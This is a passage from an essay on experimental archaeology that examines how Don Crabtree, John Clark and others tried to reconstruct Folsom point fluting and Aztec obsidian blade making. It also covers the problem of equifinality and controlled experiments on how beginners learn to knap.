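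Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Crabtree rejected the direct hand-held blow partly because it left ripples and an abrupt ending that he did not find on the Lindenmeier points. If he was right about these traces, they count against the method no matter who uses it.

Crabtree rejected other methods because he couldn't make them work. When he tried the shoulder crutch in 1940, the preform collapsed and he drove the antler tip through the palm of his left hand. In one version of the fifth method, he gripped the preform between his heels. This broke too many points, though he suggested that a more limber person might do better. He never fully explored a two-person version of the fourth method because he had no partner who could judge the blow.

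Failures of this kind are weak evidence about the past. Nels Nelson couldn't produce chips like Ishi's, even though Ishi was making them in front of him. Crabtree's seventh method uses a long-handled tool like Ishi's. Crabtree found it very satisfactory for heavy pressure flaking, but not for fluting.

### How the two surviving methods work

Crabtree prepared the stone in much the same way for both of the methods he kept:

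1. He chose flawless, glassy stone, or heated a less suitable stone to improve it, and roughed it out by percussion.
2. He pressure-flaked both faces until they were smooth and gently domed. The channel flake spreads where it meets a high spot and narrows at a hollow. If the face is too steep the flute comes out narrow, and if it is too flat the flake can spread to the edges and sever the point.
3. He flattened the base and trimmed it on either side of the centre, until a small nib stood out in line with the face he meant to flute. This was the platform, about an eighth of an inch across. He polished it so that it would not crush.
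4. He left the tip blunt, bevelled it so that the flake would clear the anvil, and polished it as well.
5. He clamped the preform by its edges between two strips of wood, about ten degrees from vertical, with the tip held firmly against the anvil.

For indirect percussion, he set a punch on the nib and struck the punch once with an elk-antler club weighing just over a pound. For pressure, he stood on the clamp, bent over and leaned his chest on a crutch whose point rested on the nib. His weight pushed downward while his knees pressed his hands outward, until the flake came away.

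In both cases he then built a new platform for the other face, slightly lower than the first, and repeated the work. A correctly placed second flake almost met the hollow left by the first, which gave the base its thin edge. He finished by pressing off two narrow diagonal flakes to remove the ridges beside the flute.

Crabtree found that certain mistakes left characteristic marks. With too much outward pressure, the flake thinned out early and came off short. With no outward pressure, the platform collapsed or the point was crushed. With too little downward pressure, the flake snapped off in a step. Archaeologists who have seen these accidents can use them to interpret ancient failures. Some Lindenmeier flutes end in a hinge before they reach the tip, and some tips came away with the channel flake. Crabtree concluded that Folsom knappers had trouble with fluting too.

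### Two procedures for one point

Early in the paper Crabtree names three candidate methods: pressure with clamp and anvil, indirect percussion with clamp and anvil, and a combination of the two. By the end he has nearly given up the combination. He calls it "disquieting" that he can make the point in two ways and cannot discard either. He thinks it unlikely that Folsom makers used both, and expects more specimens to show which one they used.

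Crabtree gives no real argument for expecting a single method. Different knappers at Lindenmeier might have preferred different methods, and one knapper might have changed methods to suit the stone. Crabtree noticed how much the flutes varied, from beautiful flakes that covered almost the whole face to narrow ones that stopped short.

Crabtree's comparisons mostly favour pressure. Indirect percussion left more obvious ripples near the tip than he saw on Lindenmeier points, though he wanted more study before deciding. It also produced straighter channel flakes, while the flutes on the ancient points curve slightly from base to tip, like those he made by pressure.

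However, the ripples depend on the stone as well as the force. In his notes on the illustrations, Crabtree says that indirect percussion left no ripples on a piece of good French flint or on fine-grained basalt, but did leave them on glass. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same stone, preferably the stone used at Lindenmeier, but he doesn't report one.

The breaks in ancient channel flakes may even favour percussion. Crabtree's own channel flakes generally came off whole when he used pressure, but usually broke into two or more pieces when he used indirect percussion. Elsewhere in the paper he says that many ancient channel flakes had broken as the makers removed them. He doesn't use this when he compares the two methods, and it would need checking, since a flake can also break later if someone steps on it.

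His copper tools add to the doubt, because Folsom knappers had no metal. The punch had a copper tip, and he also used copper on pressure tools because it kept its shape longer than antler. Crabtree knew that antler could do the work, but a difference as small as a few extra ripples might come from the copper.

Crabtree later became more critical of the paper. Knudson, his former student, recalls that in the late 1970s he said, ironically, that after all those years of work it had some major analytical errors. She still regarded it as a model for understanding a type of point through how people made it.

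### Clamps and failure rates

Crabtree ended the paper by inviting others to continue the experiments, and several did. *A History of Lithic Technological Studies in the Paleoindian Archaeology* (Potter and Sellet 2023) traces this work. In 1978 the archaeologist Jeffrey Flenniken divided the making of Lindenmeier points into explicit stages and estimated how long the work took and how often it failed. He also thought Folsom points were too delicate to clamp. J. B. Sollberger, a self-taught knapper, then fluted them in a clamp of his own design, and George Frison and Bruce Bradley experimented with Sollberger's methods. Flenniken was right that the points are delicate, since Crabtree had broken at least one by clamping it too hard, but a careful knapper can clamp them.

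Flenniken's failure rate caused a longer argument. Ahler and Geib put the failure rate in his and other fluting experiments at roughly one preform in three. Kim Akerman, who had studied the stoneworkers of the Kimberley, and John Fagan thought this was too wasteful to reflect ancient practice and, according to Potter and Sellet, blamed badly chosen methods. In 1986 Akerman and Fagan reported trying to flute fifty points by indirect percussion, using tabs of wood and antler to steady the piece. They succeeded with 42 (84%).

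That is a clear improvement, though fifty points is a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run success rate runs from about 71% to 92%. The gap also looks smaller for a single flute. If a point counts as a success only when both flutes come off, and each flute has the same probability *p* of success, the success rate for whole points is *p*². An 84% rate then means that *p* is about 92%, and a two-thirds rate means that it is about 82%. In practice the second flute is riskier because the piece is thinner by then, but a modest gain in control over each blow could still account for the difference.

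### What a success rate can show

The argument from waste depends on three doubtful assumptions: that the failures come from the method and not the knapper, that ancient knappers failed less often, and that they would have minded failing.

A modern failure rate reflects practice and choice of stone as well as technique. Akerman and Fagan fluted points with moderately experienced knappers, and suggested that Folsom knappers, who had more experience, may have done even better. This is reasonable, but their result doesn't show how a beginner would do. Danner (2017), in *Reflections in Stone Tools*, notes that Fagan had already been knapping for 15 years when he attended Crabtree's field school in 1973. To separate the effect of the method from that of the knapper, the same knappers would have to use several methods on similar preforms.

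The ancient failure rate is hard to establish. Ahler and Geib cite studies of archaeological collections that also arrive at about one failure in three. If they are right, Flenniken's rate matches the ancient evidence better than the 1986 rate does, and the improved method may succeed more often than ancient knappers did. But Crabtree warned that nobody can count finished points from the waste at a camp, because many channel flakes broke and people used others as cutting tools. Hunters also brought broken points back to camp, and knappers reworked some broken pieces into shorter points. An estimate taken from modern copies can't be used to check whether the copies are realistic, and Ellis and Payne observe in *Estimates of Failure Rates in Fluting Based on Archaeological Data* that most estimates had come from modern replication and few from archaeological remains.

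Folsom knappers might also have accepted many failures. Ahler and Geib report roughly one failed arrowhead for every finished one in the rubbish of later Plains villages, a worse rate than anyone proposes for Folsom, though they concede that an arrowhead took much less work. *The evolution of folsom fluting* argues that fluting was an unnecessary risk with a social role as well as a practical one, and suggests that it spread as part of what elders taught young people about being a good hunter. If fluting was partly a display of skill, the risk may have been part of its appeal. Bradley was puzzled that people at several sites had abandoned or deliberately broken fully fluted preforms that looked usable, which people short of stone would not normally do.

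The 84% result does show that fluting can be less wasteful than Flenniken's trials suggested, which weakens the argument that it was too difficult for all but a few specialists. But the archaeological evidence against that argument is more direct. Ahler and Geib point out that waste from fluting turns up at almost every Folsom site that wasn't used only for killing animals. At the Stewart's Cattle Guard site, fluting seems to have gone on around each of several family hearths.

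### Whether anyone has found the method

In 1997 and 1999 researchers met at the University of Texas for workshops on how Folsom people made their points. The university reported that the first workshop produced dozens of points without resolving the process. More than 25 scholars were due at the second, where they planned to use only materials available to hunters ten thousand years ago, which would avoid the problem of Crabtree's copper. They also wanted equipment as simple and light as possible, to suit people who moved around a lot. This preference is sensible, but it could lead researchers to reject a heavier tool that people left at a camp or remade when they needed it. In 1999 Ahler and Geib still considered the question unanswered.

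In *The Making of Folsom Points*, Bob Patten, who had experimented for nearly fifty years, favours direct percussion against an anvil. He argues that this method fits the physics of fracture and the archaeological evidence, and that Folsom people would have needed no special equipment or new way of flaking. It sounds close to Crabtree's third method, which Crabtree gave up, having had little or no success with it. Patten adds that all the proposed techniques work to some degree, so he cannot be sure that his is the right one.

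At one time Patten fluted by freehand percussion. According to a guide to making Folsom points from Archaeology Southwest, a non-profit organisation, this reproduces ancient flute scars very well, such as those on an unfinished piece from Barger Gulch, another Colorado site. Crabtree had rejected freehand percussion because he thought it left the wrong scars. His claim was about the finest Lindenmeier points, so the two judgements could both be correct. Alternatively, Patten may have been able to do things with a hammer that Crabtree could not. Comparing scars by eye won't show which explanation is right.

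Researchers know much more about the order of the work than about how the makers applied force. Patten describes broken preforms on which the maker had finished and fluted one face before attempting the second flute. A preform that split during the second attempt shows this order clearly, and Crabtree followed the same order. Ahler and Geib note that the process was strikingly uniform over a large area. Most researchers connect this uniformity with a device for holding the preform, with the way people attached the points to their shafts, or with both.

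But nobody has shown which fluting method the makers used. Potter and Sellet conclude that decades of replication mainly showed that a point can be fluted in many ways. They also note that the knappers tried methods and recorded what happened instead of controlling the variables and testing a hypothesis, so these were not strict experiments. In a stricter test, several knappers would flute the same kind of stone by each method, using antler tips. Analysts who did not know which method produced which flake would then compare the ripples, curvature and breaks with those on flakes from Lindenmeier.

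## A perfect copy made by the wrong method: Aztec obsidian blades

Spanish friars and a royal physician left several descriptions of how Aztec (also called Mexica) craftsmen made obsidian blades, whereas nobody who watched a Folsom knapper left any. Don Crabtree learned to make such blades too, but he concluded that nobody could make them the way the Spaniards described. About ten years later, the archaeologist John Clark made them in roughly that way, sitting on the ground and using a different tool.

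### Razors from a black stone

The Aztec blades, called *prismatic blades*, are thin and very regular, with one or two ridges along the back left by the scars of earlier blades. The knapper presses blade after blade off from around a core, which gets thinner until it is too small to use. The Aztecs shaved with the blades and set them into the edges of wooden swords.

Blades yield a lot of cutting edge for the stone used. At Crabtree's field school in 1971, Payson Sheets and Guy Muto made 83 blades from an 820-gram core. Clark, who later reviewed more than a century of blade experiments, reports that this gave 2.1 centimetres of sharp edge per gram of core, or about 17 metres in all.

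The Spaniards who described the craft were partly arguing that Native Americans had the intellect of full human beings, and they used the ingenuity of the technique as evidence. Gerónimo de Mendieta wrote one of the most detailed accounts, and another friar, Juan de Torquemada, copied it into a book of 1615. In this account the worker sits on the ground with a cylinder of obsidian roughly 20 centimetres long and nearly as thick as a leg. He has a staff three cubits long, about 125 centimetres, with a shorter and thicker piece of wood tied to the end. He grips the stone with his bare feet, and with both hands he sets the tool against the edge of the stone's flat end and presses towards his chest, and a blade springs off.

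### Crabtree's crutch and clamp

Crabtree said it took him about twenty years to work out how to make these blades. He described his method in *Mesoamerican Polyhedral Cores and Prismatic Blades* (Crabtree, 1968). He laid two lengths of timber side by side, tied them loosely at one end and placed the core between them near the tie. Then he pushed a cobble between the timbers from the other end, which tightened their grip until the core bit slightly into the wood.

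He pressed the blades off with a chest crutch, much as he did when fluting Folsom points. He stood on the clamp and pushed down and outward. The crutch was T-shaped and about 80 centimetres long, and its tip, usually copper, sat close to the edge of the core.

He had also tried striking blades off, both directly and with a punch. The struck blades had ripples, irregular edges and large bulbs that he did not find on the ancient blades. His pressed blades had the same straight edges and tiny platforms as the originals, and he called the blades and cores "true replicas".

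Crabtree had made thousands of blades, but he was less reliable on how he controlled them. He had always believed that he could feel a blade bend as it tore loose, and he wrongly thought he was steering it at that moment. Then colleagues at Idaho State University filmed him at 5,000 frames a second. The blades came off in about 1/1,250 of a second, much too fast for anyone to react, though Crabtree said he may have hurried because the camera ran out of film in a fifth of a second. He concluded that he must set up the movement in advance and that his muscles then carried it out without conscious direction.

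His instructions also left things out. Clark reports that James Winn, a self-taught knapper, built the clamp from published sketches but could not stop the core from turning. Winn watched a film of Crabtree several times before he noticed what looked like a bolt squeezing the timbers together. None of the descriptions he had read mentioned a bolt. Clark had also been stuck until Sheets sent him a photograph of a clamp.

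After succeeding with the crutch, Crabtree went back to Torquemada and tried to fit the text to his own method. He suggested that the seated worker was only preparing the core. He also proposed changing "or" in the translation to "and", so that the worker held the stone as if with pincers and a carpenter's vice, which would add a clamp to the account.

He also had physical reasons. He thought a blade needed so much outward pressure that nobody's feet could hold the core still, and the slightest movement would spoil that blade and the ones after it. The sharp ridges would cut the worker's feet, and a crutch more than five feet long was far too long to use. He wrote "This simply will not work" about the picture of a seated man with such a crutch, and invited readers to try it.

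He was right about that picture. But the crutch in it came from earlier readers of the Spanish texts, and the Aztecs had used a different tool.

### How a hook became a crutch

Clark traces the mistake to 1861, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor published an English translation of Torquemada. Tylor also used a description by the physician Francisco Hernández, who had compared the tool to a crossbow. Tylor took this to mean a T-shaped tool with a crosspiece that the worker held against his chest.

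By coincidence, people elsewhere on the continent did use a tool like that. In 1886 George Sellers published what the painter George Catlin had told him about stoneworkers in the western United States. Their tool was a shaft 30 inches to four feet long, with a bone or horn point and, for some kinds of work, a crosspiece for the chest. They held large stones between their feet, or secured a stone between two strips of wood and stood on the strips.

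William Henry Holmes of the Smithsonian noticed how similar this sounded to Torquemada's account. In 1919 he published a drawing of an imaginary scene that combined the two. His caption named both sources, but Clark thinks the drawing influenced later knappers more than the written descriptions did.

Knappers then tried the combined version. In 1932 the French knapper Léon Coutier said it was "absolutely impossible" for a seated man to press off a blade, and that he had succeeded with a punch instead. In 1941 Crabtree spent two months at a laboratory in Ohio where William Ellis had illustrated the crutch much as Holmes had.

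The correction came from a drawing of the tool in the work of the friar Bernardino de Sahagún, which Charles Fletcher published in 1970. It shows a long staff with a shorter piece of wood attached to form a hook. The Aztecs called this tool an *itzcolotli*. In *Mesoamerican Prismatic Blade Manufacture*, an early draft of his 1982 paper, Clark (1979) suggested why Hernández had mentioned a crossbow. Crossbows of the period, and early guns, had hooks at the stock end, so Hernández may have been comparing the tool to that hook.

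Tylor and Holmes had each filled a gap in one account with a detail from another. The result was a seated Aztec with a crutch far longer than the ones Catlin described. When this method failed, Coutier and Crabtree blamed the Spanish witnesses or their translators.

### Trying the hooked tool

Clark had planned to write in his master's thesis that Crabtree rediscovered the Aztec technique by following Torquemada. But when he compared the two methods, he found very little in common. He decided to assume the Spaniards were essentially correct, though they might have missed small details, and to see whether he could make blades as they described.

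He built a hooked staff 150 centimetres long, using the proportions in Sahagún's drawing, and gave it a copper tip because he knew copper worked. He first clamped a core upside down to check that the tool could remove a blade, and it could. Then he tried to hold the core with only his feet and failed, as Crabtree had said he would.

Crabtree himself suggested getting round this by planting a post in the ground to support the far end of the core. Clark made good blades with the post, but soon found that a small hollow in hard earth worked just as well. He pressed the core into the hollow with his feet, and his heels held it better than his toes. The ridges did not cut his feet, even when he tried to cut himself on them.

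In the version he preferred, the core lay flat on the ground with its platform facing him. He rested the end of the staff against his abdomen and placed the tip of the hook on the upper rim of the platform. He pushed with his abdominal muscles, then pulled the shaft towards his chest with both hands. A good blade flew a few centimetres into the air, turned over and landed near the core.

| | Spanish accounts | Crutch and clamp (1968) | Hooked tool (1979) |
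|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Staff of three cubits with a piece of wood tied to the end | T-shaped crutch, about 80 cm | Hooked staff, 150 cm |
| Tip | Wood; no separate tip mentioned | Usually copper | Copper; hardwood with poor results |
| Posture | Sitting on the ground | Standing on the clamp, bent over | Sitting on the ground |
| Holding the core | Bare feet | Wooden clamp | Bare feet, with a post or hollow for the far end |
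| Direction of effort | Towards the chest | Down and outward | Push with the abdomen, then pull towards the chest |
| Speed | More than twenty blades "in a very short time" | Slow, because the worker keeps resetting the clamp | Quicker to turn the core, but not timed |

The hooked tool fits the Spanish accounts much better than the crutch does. But Clark also had to add a detail they leave out, a hollow in the ground. He took the idea from Sellers, whose account had already caused so much trouble. This is a smaller liberty than inventing a clamp, since an observer could easily overlook a hollow under a man's feet.

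The tip was a bigger problem. Clark's tropical hardwood was so hard that it slid off the platform. An oak tip made two blades before the wood compacted and became slick too, and a notch helped only for a while. Other knappers have since done better with wood. In 2009, Greg Nunn took off about 40 fine blades in a row using a hooked tool with an ironwood tip.

The hook may not even have been the working end. An earlier writer, P. Marcou, thought the craftsman pressed with the end of the staff itself, and that the extra piece of wood was there for its weight, as Mendieta said. Clark still described the hook as only his best guess more than thirty years after his first trials.

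### Speed and practice

Clark had argued that the clamp was too slow. The eighteenth-century historian Francisco Clavijero wrote that a craftsman could make more than a hundred blades in an hour, and a worker who had to keep loosening and tightening a clamp would struggle to match that. But Clavijero was not an eyewitness, and in 1979 Clark admitted that he had not timed either method.

He came close to doing so in 1981, but with the other tool. He sat down, held a core with his feet as Catlin had described, and used a short chest crutch that Flenniken had left with him. He made 290 blades in less than two hours, or about one every 25 seconds, including stops to repair mistakes. "I still don't know what to think," he wrote to Gene Titmus, the knapper who had worked with Crabtree on Folsom points.

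This result weakens two earlier arguments. It shows that a seated worker can use a chest crutch if it is short enough. It also suggests that the speed came from holding the core with the feet, so fast production is no reason to prefer the hook. But the core had a carefully ground platform, which Clark considered his biggest advantage, and a rougher one would have slowed him down.

A conference at Pachuca in Mexico that January had already shown how much the core matters. Clark shaped one there with a hammerstone, and Flenniken and Titmus, experienced blademakers who were used to cores with sawn surfaces, could not press a single blade from it. Clark then stood on the other side of the core, reached back between his legs with the same crutch, and took off a series of large blades. He was pressing at about 105 degrees to the platform instead of 75. Once Flenniken and Titmus copied his position,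 they succeeded too. If Clark had not been there, they might reasonably have reported that a crutch could not start a core of that kind.

Titmus later took up the hooked tool and practised with it for more than ten years. He compared his first attempts at holding a core with his feet to threading a needle in boxing gloves. Eventually he braced his back against a fence and wedged the far end of the core into a notched board partly buried in front of him. He made more than 5,000 blades this way, and he and Clark published the technique in 2003. Clark had wanted to know whether the method was possible, and stopped once he had shown that it was. Titmus showed how well someone could do it after long practice, but he used a fence and a board, which no Spanish account mentions.

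### Marks on the blades

If the crutch and the hook can both make good blades, archaeologists need some other trace to tell them apart. Dan Healan found the most promising candidate by accident while learning to use Crabtree's clamp at Flenniken's field school. Four of his blades came off short, with odd splintering along the edge. When he put each one back on the core, he saw that the edge had hit the wood of the clamp as the blade came off. He called this damage *counterflaking*.

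In 1984 Healan and Janet Kerley reported the same damage on ten blades from workshops at Tula, a city north of the Aztec capital that predated the Aztec empire. They took it as evidence that the Tula knappers had used wooden clamps. This was a good use of a process trace, because it depended on how the blade left the core rather than on how the finished blade looked.

Clark heard about the idea before publication and spent seven hours trying to reproduce the damage. He deliberately removed blades where they would strike the clamp. Many broke and he ruined three cores, but none of the blades showed counterflaking. Some had forced the jaws open for an instant and come off undamaged. He then found the damage on three blades he had made years earlier from cores held with his feet. Pelegrin had independently seen it on blades from cores held in a forked stick. Counterflaking alone therefore no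 longer showed that a knapper had used a clamp. Clark published his objection in the same year as Healan and Kerley's article.

Clark still thinks the *pattern* of damage may help. A new core is usually widest at the platform, so a clamp touches it mainly there. He expects clamps to damage the platform end of the first few rounds of blades, and to do less damage once the core is regular and the blades are more predictable. A small core is harder to hold with the feet than a large one, so damage from this method should appear on late blades, at any point along their length. A forked stick keeps touching the core in the same places, so it should damage the platform end of blades from start to finish.

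Archaeologists could check this if they knew the order in which blades came off, which is sometimes possible. Clark sorted a hoard of 73 whole blades from the Maya site of Lagartero by the core they came from, and counted at least eleven cores. But his predictions rest mostly on geometry, and his evidence from foot-held cores was only three damaged blades.

The tip of the tool also leaves marks on the blade. When Sheets and Muto used a blunt hardwood tip to make two blades, it produced small, flat bulbs with a pronounced lip and none of the secondary scars that often appear on a bulb. Copper gave larger bulbs, smaller lips and more scars. Clark's tests of other materials generally agreed, but the tips also differed in shape, so he could not attribute all the differences to the material. Marks like these could show whether Aztec craftsmen used wood, but not whether the wood was on a hook or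 a crutch.

In 1979 Clark suggested another trace of the hooked tool. When a blade breaks off short, it leaves a lump on the core. Clark could place a crutch directly on the lump but not the hook, so with the hook he often had to turn the core round and press a blade from the other end. He thought this might partly explain the blades with scars running in both directions found at Mesoamerican sites. But Crabtree describes the same repair with a crutch, so such blades are weak evidence of which tool was used unless they turn out to be much more common with one.

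### The shape of the core

When Clark used a clamp, he found it convenient to take as many blades as he could from one side of the core before resetting the clamp. This gave the core flat sides and a rectangular section, while most ancient cores are round. When he held the core with his feet, he could turn it a little after each blade and work round it in a spiral. The Swiss engineer and knapper Peter Kelterborn later studied long used-up cores and concluded that their makers had aimed to remove blades consecutively. That fits holding the core with the feet, but a patient worker could do the same with a clamp, and Crabtree made round cores with his.

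The shape of Titmus's cores raises a doubt about the hook. They look like bullets, widest at the platform and pointed at the far end. Clark had seen a few ancient cores like this, but most ancient cores are widest near the far end. He suspects that the fence and the board caused the difference, because they let Titmus work at a steep angle and with more force than the job needs. If so, core shape reflects the angle and support at least as much as the tool, and Titmus has the right tool but isn't using it quite the right way.

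The knappers disagree about how closely even the blades match ancient ones. Titmus, who had watched Crabtree at work, told Clark in 1987 that blades from Crabtree's method never looked like ancient ones to him, while those from the hooked tool did. Kelterborn built a machine with two levers to press off blades. He found no significant difference between its blades and Titmus's, and no diagnostic difference between its blades and ancient ones. Titmus may have noticed something that Kelterborn did not measure, or he may have seen a difference because he expected one, since he knew which blades were which.

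Another problem affects both methods. The latest blades in Mesoamerica, which match the Spanish descriptions, came from cores whose platforms the makers had pecked and ground. According to Clark, experiments up to 2012 had produced credible copies of earlier kinds of blade but not of these. So Crabtree's "true replicas" were good copies of prismatic blades in general, but not of the blades the Spaniards saw.

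### When several methods fit

A little probability shows why equifinality makes it unsafe to infer a procedure from a good copy, as Crabtree did. Suppose that an archaeologist is comparing two procedures, the hook and the crutch. After seeing how well the copies match, the odds should change like this:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | hook) ÷ P(match | crutch)

If both tools produce matching blades equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, so even a perfect copy gives no reason to prefer either tool. The evidence for the hook comes from Sahagún's drawing and the written accounts. Folsom points have no such record, which is one reason Crabtree could not choose between his last two methods for making them. Researchers who try to infer a neural network's procedure from its output alone face the same difficulty.

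A trace helps identify the method when one method produces it more often than the other. Counterflaking seemed to be such a trace until Clark found it on foot-held blades. Researchers can only compare methods that somebody has thought of. Crabtree compared pressure against a hammer and a punch, and had good reason to choose pressure. He could not compare the crutch with the hook because he did not know about the hook.

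Other knappers have ruled out methods too quickly. In 1968 Crabtree argued that the tiny platforms on Mesoamerican blades were evidence of pressure, but soon afterwards he produced equally small platforms by direct percussion with the worn edge of a cobble. Flenniken wrote that certain Siberian blades could only have come from a core held tightly in a wooden clamp, but Clark notes that Flenniken did not mention trying any other method.

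Archaeologists had likewise thought that knappers needed a punch to make the regular blades found at some early farming sites in the Near East. Philip Wilke and Leslie Quintero worked through more than 300 cores and reproduced all the features of those blades with a soft hammerstone. This shows that knappers didn't need a punch, though they may still have used one.

Callahan came close to a similar mistake with small blades from Denmark. He held a core in his hand and pressed with a short piece of antler, which took all his strength and produced poor blades. Then he switched to a longer piece and easily removed thirty blades. If he had stopped after the first attempt, he might have concluded that the Danish knappers needed a clamp. He decided that they had held their cores in the hand, partly because this was the simplest method that worked. Simplicity is a reasonable place to start, but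 people who already owned a clamp for other jobs might have found the clamp simpler.

Physical limits are a better reason to rule out a method. The Russian researchers P. V. Volkov and E. Iou Guiria made more than 2,000 blades to find the limits of different techniques. They calculated that an ancient flint blade from Ukraine, 23 centimetres long and 2.6 wide, had taken about 300 kilograms of force to make. Even a skilled person can't exert that much by leaning on a crutch, so the researchers concluded that the blade's maker had used a lever. Someone might still find a way to make such a blade with less force, but clumsiness no longer plausibly explains a failure to make one with a crutch.

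By a strict standard, nobody has yet replicated Mesoamerican blades. Clark says a real replication would begin with a careful description of one ancient collection. The experimenters would then reproduce its range of variation using several techniques, and compare the results of each with the originals in detail. None of the blade experiments he reviewed had done all this. He classes them as technical research, which establishes what a given technique does to stone. This avoids the problem of equifinality, because the experimenter already knows which technique produced the marks.

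### Do archaeologists need to knap?

In 1986 Flenniken and Anan Raymond used experiments with stone points to challenge a standard way of dating sites. They argued that breakage and reworking could change a point from one recognised type into another, so its shape was an unreliable guide to its age. David Hurst Thomas, who had developed a widely used classification of such points for the Great Basin of the western United States, published a reply the same year.

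Thomas objected to the replicators' claim to authority as well as to their conclusions. According to Clark, some of them held that nobody could understand stone tools without knapping experience. Thomas thought knapping encouraged "conceit" and "myopia", and that the most interesting approaches came from people who did not knap. Clark believes this exchange helped turn the profession against knapping, and reports that some analysts now avoid it for fear of losing their objectivity.

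The Aztec case supports part of Thomas's complaint. Crabtree wrote that "only by replicating can we change theory to fact", and his skill made him confident about what other people could not do. When the text conflicted with his own experience of knapping, he proposed changing it. Fletcher corrected him using a drawing, without making a blade.

But this is only a reason not to treat knappers as the final authority, and experiments still have many uses. *Test, Model, and Method Validation* (2016), by Metin Eren and colleagues, describes three. Archaeologists can test a specific claim about stone tools, build a model that predicts what they should find, or check whether an analytical method works. None of these requires assuming that a modern copy reveals the ancient procedure.

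Clark's work contains an example of each. He tested the claim that a seated worker could not hold a core with his feet, and one success was enough to refute it. His expected patterns of counterflaking give archaeologists a model to compare with real collections. He also checked a method by searching through his old blades, and found that counterflaking did not identify clamps. Equifinality is not an objection to experiments used in these ways, but it is still an objection to Crabtree's stronger claim and to treating a convincing copy as the end of the inquiry.

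In *Speculation Made Material* (2022), the philosopher Adrian Currie defends experimental archaeology differently. He argues that it gives people *maker's knowledge*, a practical understanding that comes from making things and helps them form and criticise hypotheses. This answers the objection that knapping only narrows people's thinking. Healan recognised what had splintered his blades because he was holding the blade and the core. Clark had his own blades to check, so he saw the weakness in Healan's conclusion.

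The value of a maker's knowledge doesn't mean that every analyst must knap, since people without it can also find decisive evidence, as Fletcher did. But Sahagún's drawing could only show which tool the Aztecs had. Two of the best knappers of the century had said that a seated man couldn't press off blades with it, and Clark had to sit down and try it to show that this was possible.

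## Controlled experiments on learning to knap and on reading method from stone

Clark needed only one success to show that a seated man could press off blades, but finding out how a skill passes from one person to another, or how reliably a mark on a flake indicates a method, takes many people and a comparison group. Researchers have run such experiments since the 1990s, mostly with volunteers who had never struck a flake. Many of the researchers wanted to know whether the first toolmakers needed language. Their results also show how much of the craft a beginner can learn from finished flakes, from watching and from explanation.

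### Five minutes to learn

In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) compared five ways of passing on Oldowan knapping. This early kind of toolmaking appeared about 2.6 million years ago and consists mainly of striking sharp flakes from a stone.

The researchers recruited 184 students at the University of St Andrews. Each student had five minutes to learn, with a flint core, a granite hammerstone and whatever help the condition allowed. The student then had up to 20 minutes to make as many good flakes as possible from one core, and afterwards acted as tutor to the next student in a chain. Trained experimenters tutored the first student in each chain. Students earned more if they knapped well and, in the teaching conditions, if their pupils did too.

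The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first student in a chain. The quality score takes account of each flake's mass, diameter and length of cutting edge.

| Condition | What the student could learn from | Hits that gave a usable flake | Usable share of flakes | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | The tutor's flakes | 3% | 55% | 13.0 |
| Imitation or emulation | Also watching the tutor | 4% | 58% | 15.7 |
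| Basic teaching | Also slowed-down blows and help with the grip | 6% | 72% | 15.4 |
| Gestural teaching | Also any gestures | 7% | 72% | 19.8 |
| Verbal teaching | Also speech | 10% | 73% | 23.6 |

Students who watched a tutor did little better than students who saw only the flakes. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the blow is too fast for an onlooker to see exactly where it lands or the angle of the platform, whereas a tutor who is teaching can slow down and point. This fits Nels Nelson's experience of watching Ishi and failing to match his chips.

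The reverse-engineering students were in roughly an archaeologist's position, with finished flakes, suitable stone and a hammer, but they had only five minutes, compared with the decades archaeologists have had. The estimates are also imprecise, because only six students in each condition learned directly from an experimenter. For verbal teaching, the 95% interval for usable flakes per hit runs from 7% to 16%.

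The advantage of teaching faded along the chains, and by the fifth student performance was about the same across conditions. The researchers transcribed what the verbal tutors said and checked it against established knapping practice. Correct advice about platform angle and the ridges that guide a flake soon disappeared, while advice about striking near the platform edge lasted longer. The researchers attribute the decline to the short learning time, and think the benefits of teaching would have lasted longer if students had had more time and could alternate lessons with practice on their own.

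*Learner tests* like this one judge an account of a skill by whether someone taught from it performs better. They can mislead if the pupil understands the account but can't yet do what it describes, as seems to have happened in an experiment on a tool that is harder to make.

### Speech and gesture

Putt, Woods and Franciscus (2014), in *The Role of Verbal Interaction During Experimental Bifacial Stone Tool Manufacture*, asked beginners to make bifaces, which are tools flaked on both faces. Woods, an experienced knapper, taught two groups for an hour a week over five weeks. He spoke to the 13 people in one group but only demonstrated, pointed and handled the stones for the 11 in the other.

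The beginners produced 334 attempted bifaces. John Whittaker, a specialist in stone tools, rated them without knowing that they came from two groups, and the researchers measured their outline and symmetry by computer. Neither the ratings nor the measurements differed significantly between the groups.

The waste did differ, because the groups prepared their platforms differently and the nonverbal group made more efficient flakes, which were larger for their weight. Putt and colleagues think the verbal group tried to copy actions of the instructor that were beyond their ability. If so, Woods's advice could have been correct and still have temporarily held his pupils back.

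An earlier experiment also found no benefit from speech. Ohnuma, Aoki and Akazawa (1997, *Transmission of Tool-making through Verbal and Non-verbal Communication*) taught university students the Levallois technique, in which a knapper shapes the core so that the next blow releases a flake of a planned form. Students who had spoken instruction did not differ significantly from those who had none in how often they succeeded or how long they took. The experimenter judged each student only as successful or not, and Morgan and colleagues point out that this could hide smaller differences.

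The groups were also small, with ten students each. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Putt's groups were not much bigger. Neither experiment is good evidence that speech makes no difference.

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech without gesture, a condition the other studies had left out. They gave 71 people a short session on Oldowan flaking with gesture alone, speech alone, both or neither. On average, 15% of flakes were usable with no instruction, 19% with speech alone, 27% with gesture alone and 30% with both. Speech alone was not significantly better than no instruction on any of the four measures of skill, and the people who received it were less satisfied with their teaching.

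Cataldo and colleagues also dispute how strongly Morgan's experiment supports teaching with speech. Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence across their six measures that verbal teaching beat gestural teaching, but Cataldo and colleagues say the advantage was not significant on any single measure. Their own speech-and-gesture group had only 11 people and did better on average than the gesture group on three of the four measures, though not significantly. The two experiments therefore agree fairly well. Adding speech to gesture probably helps a beginner somewhat, and speech without any showing is close to useless in so short a lesson.

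### Who remembers the method?

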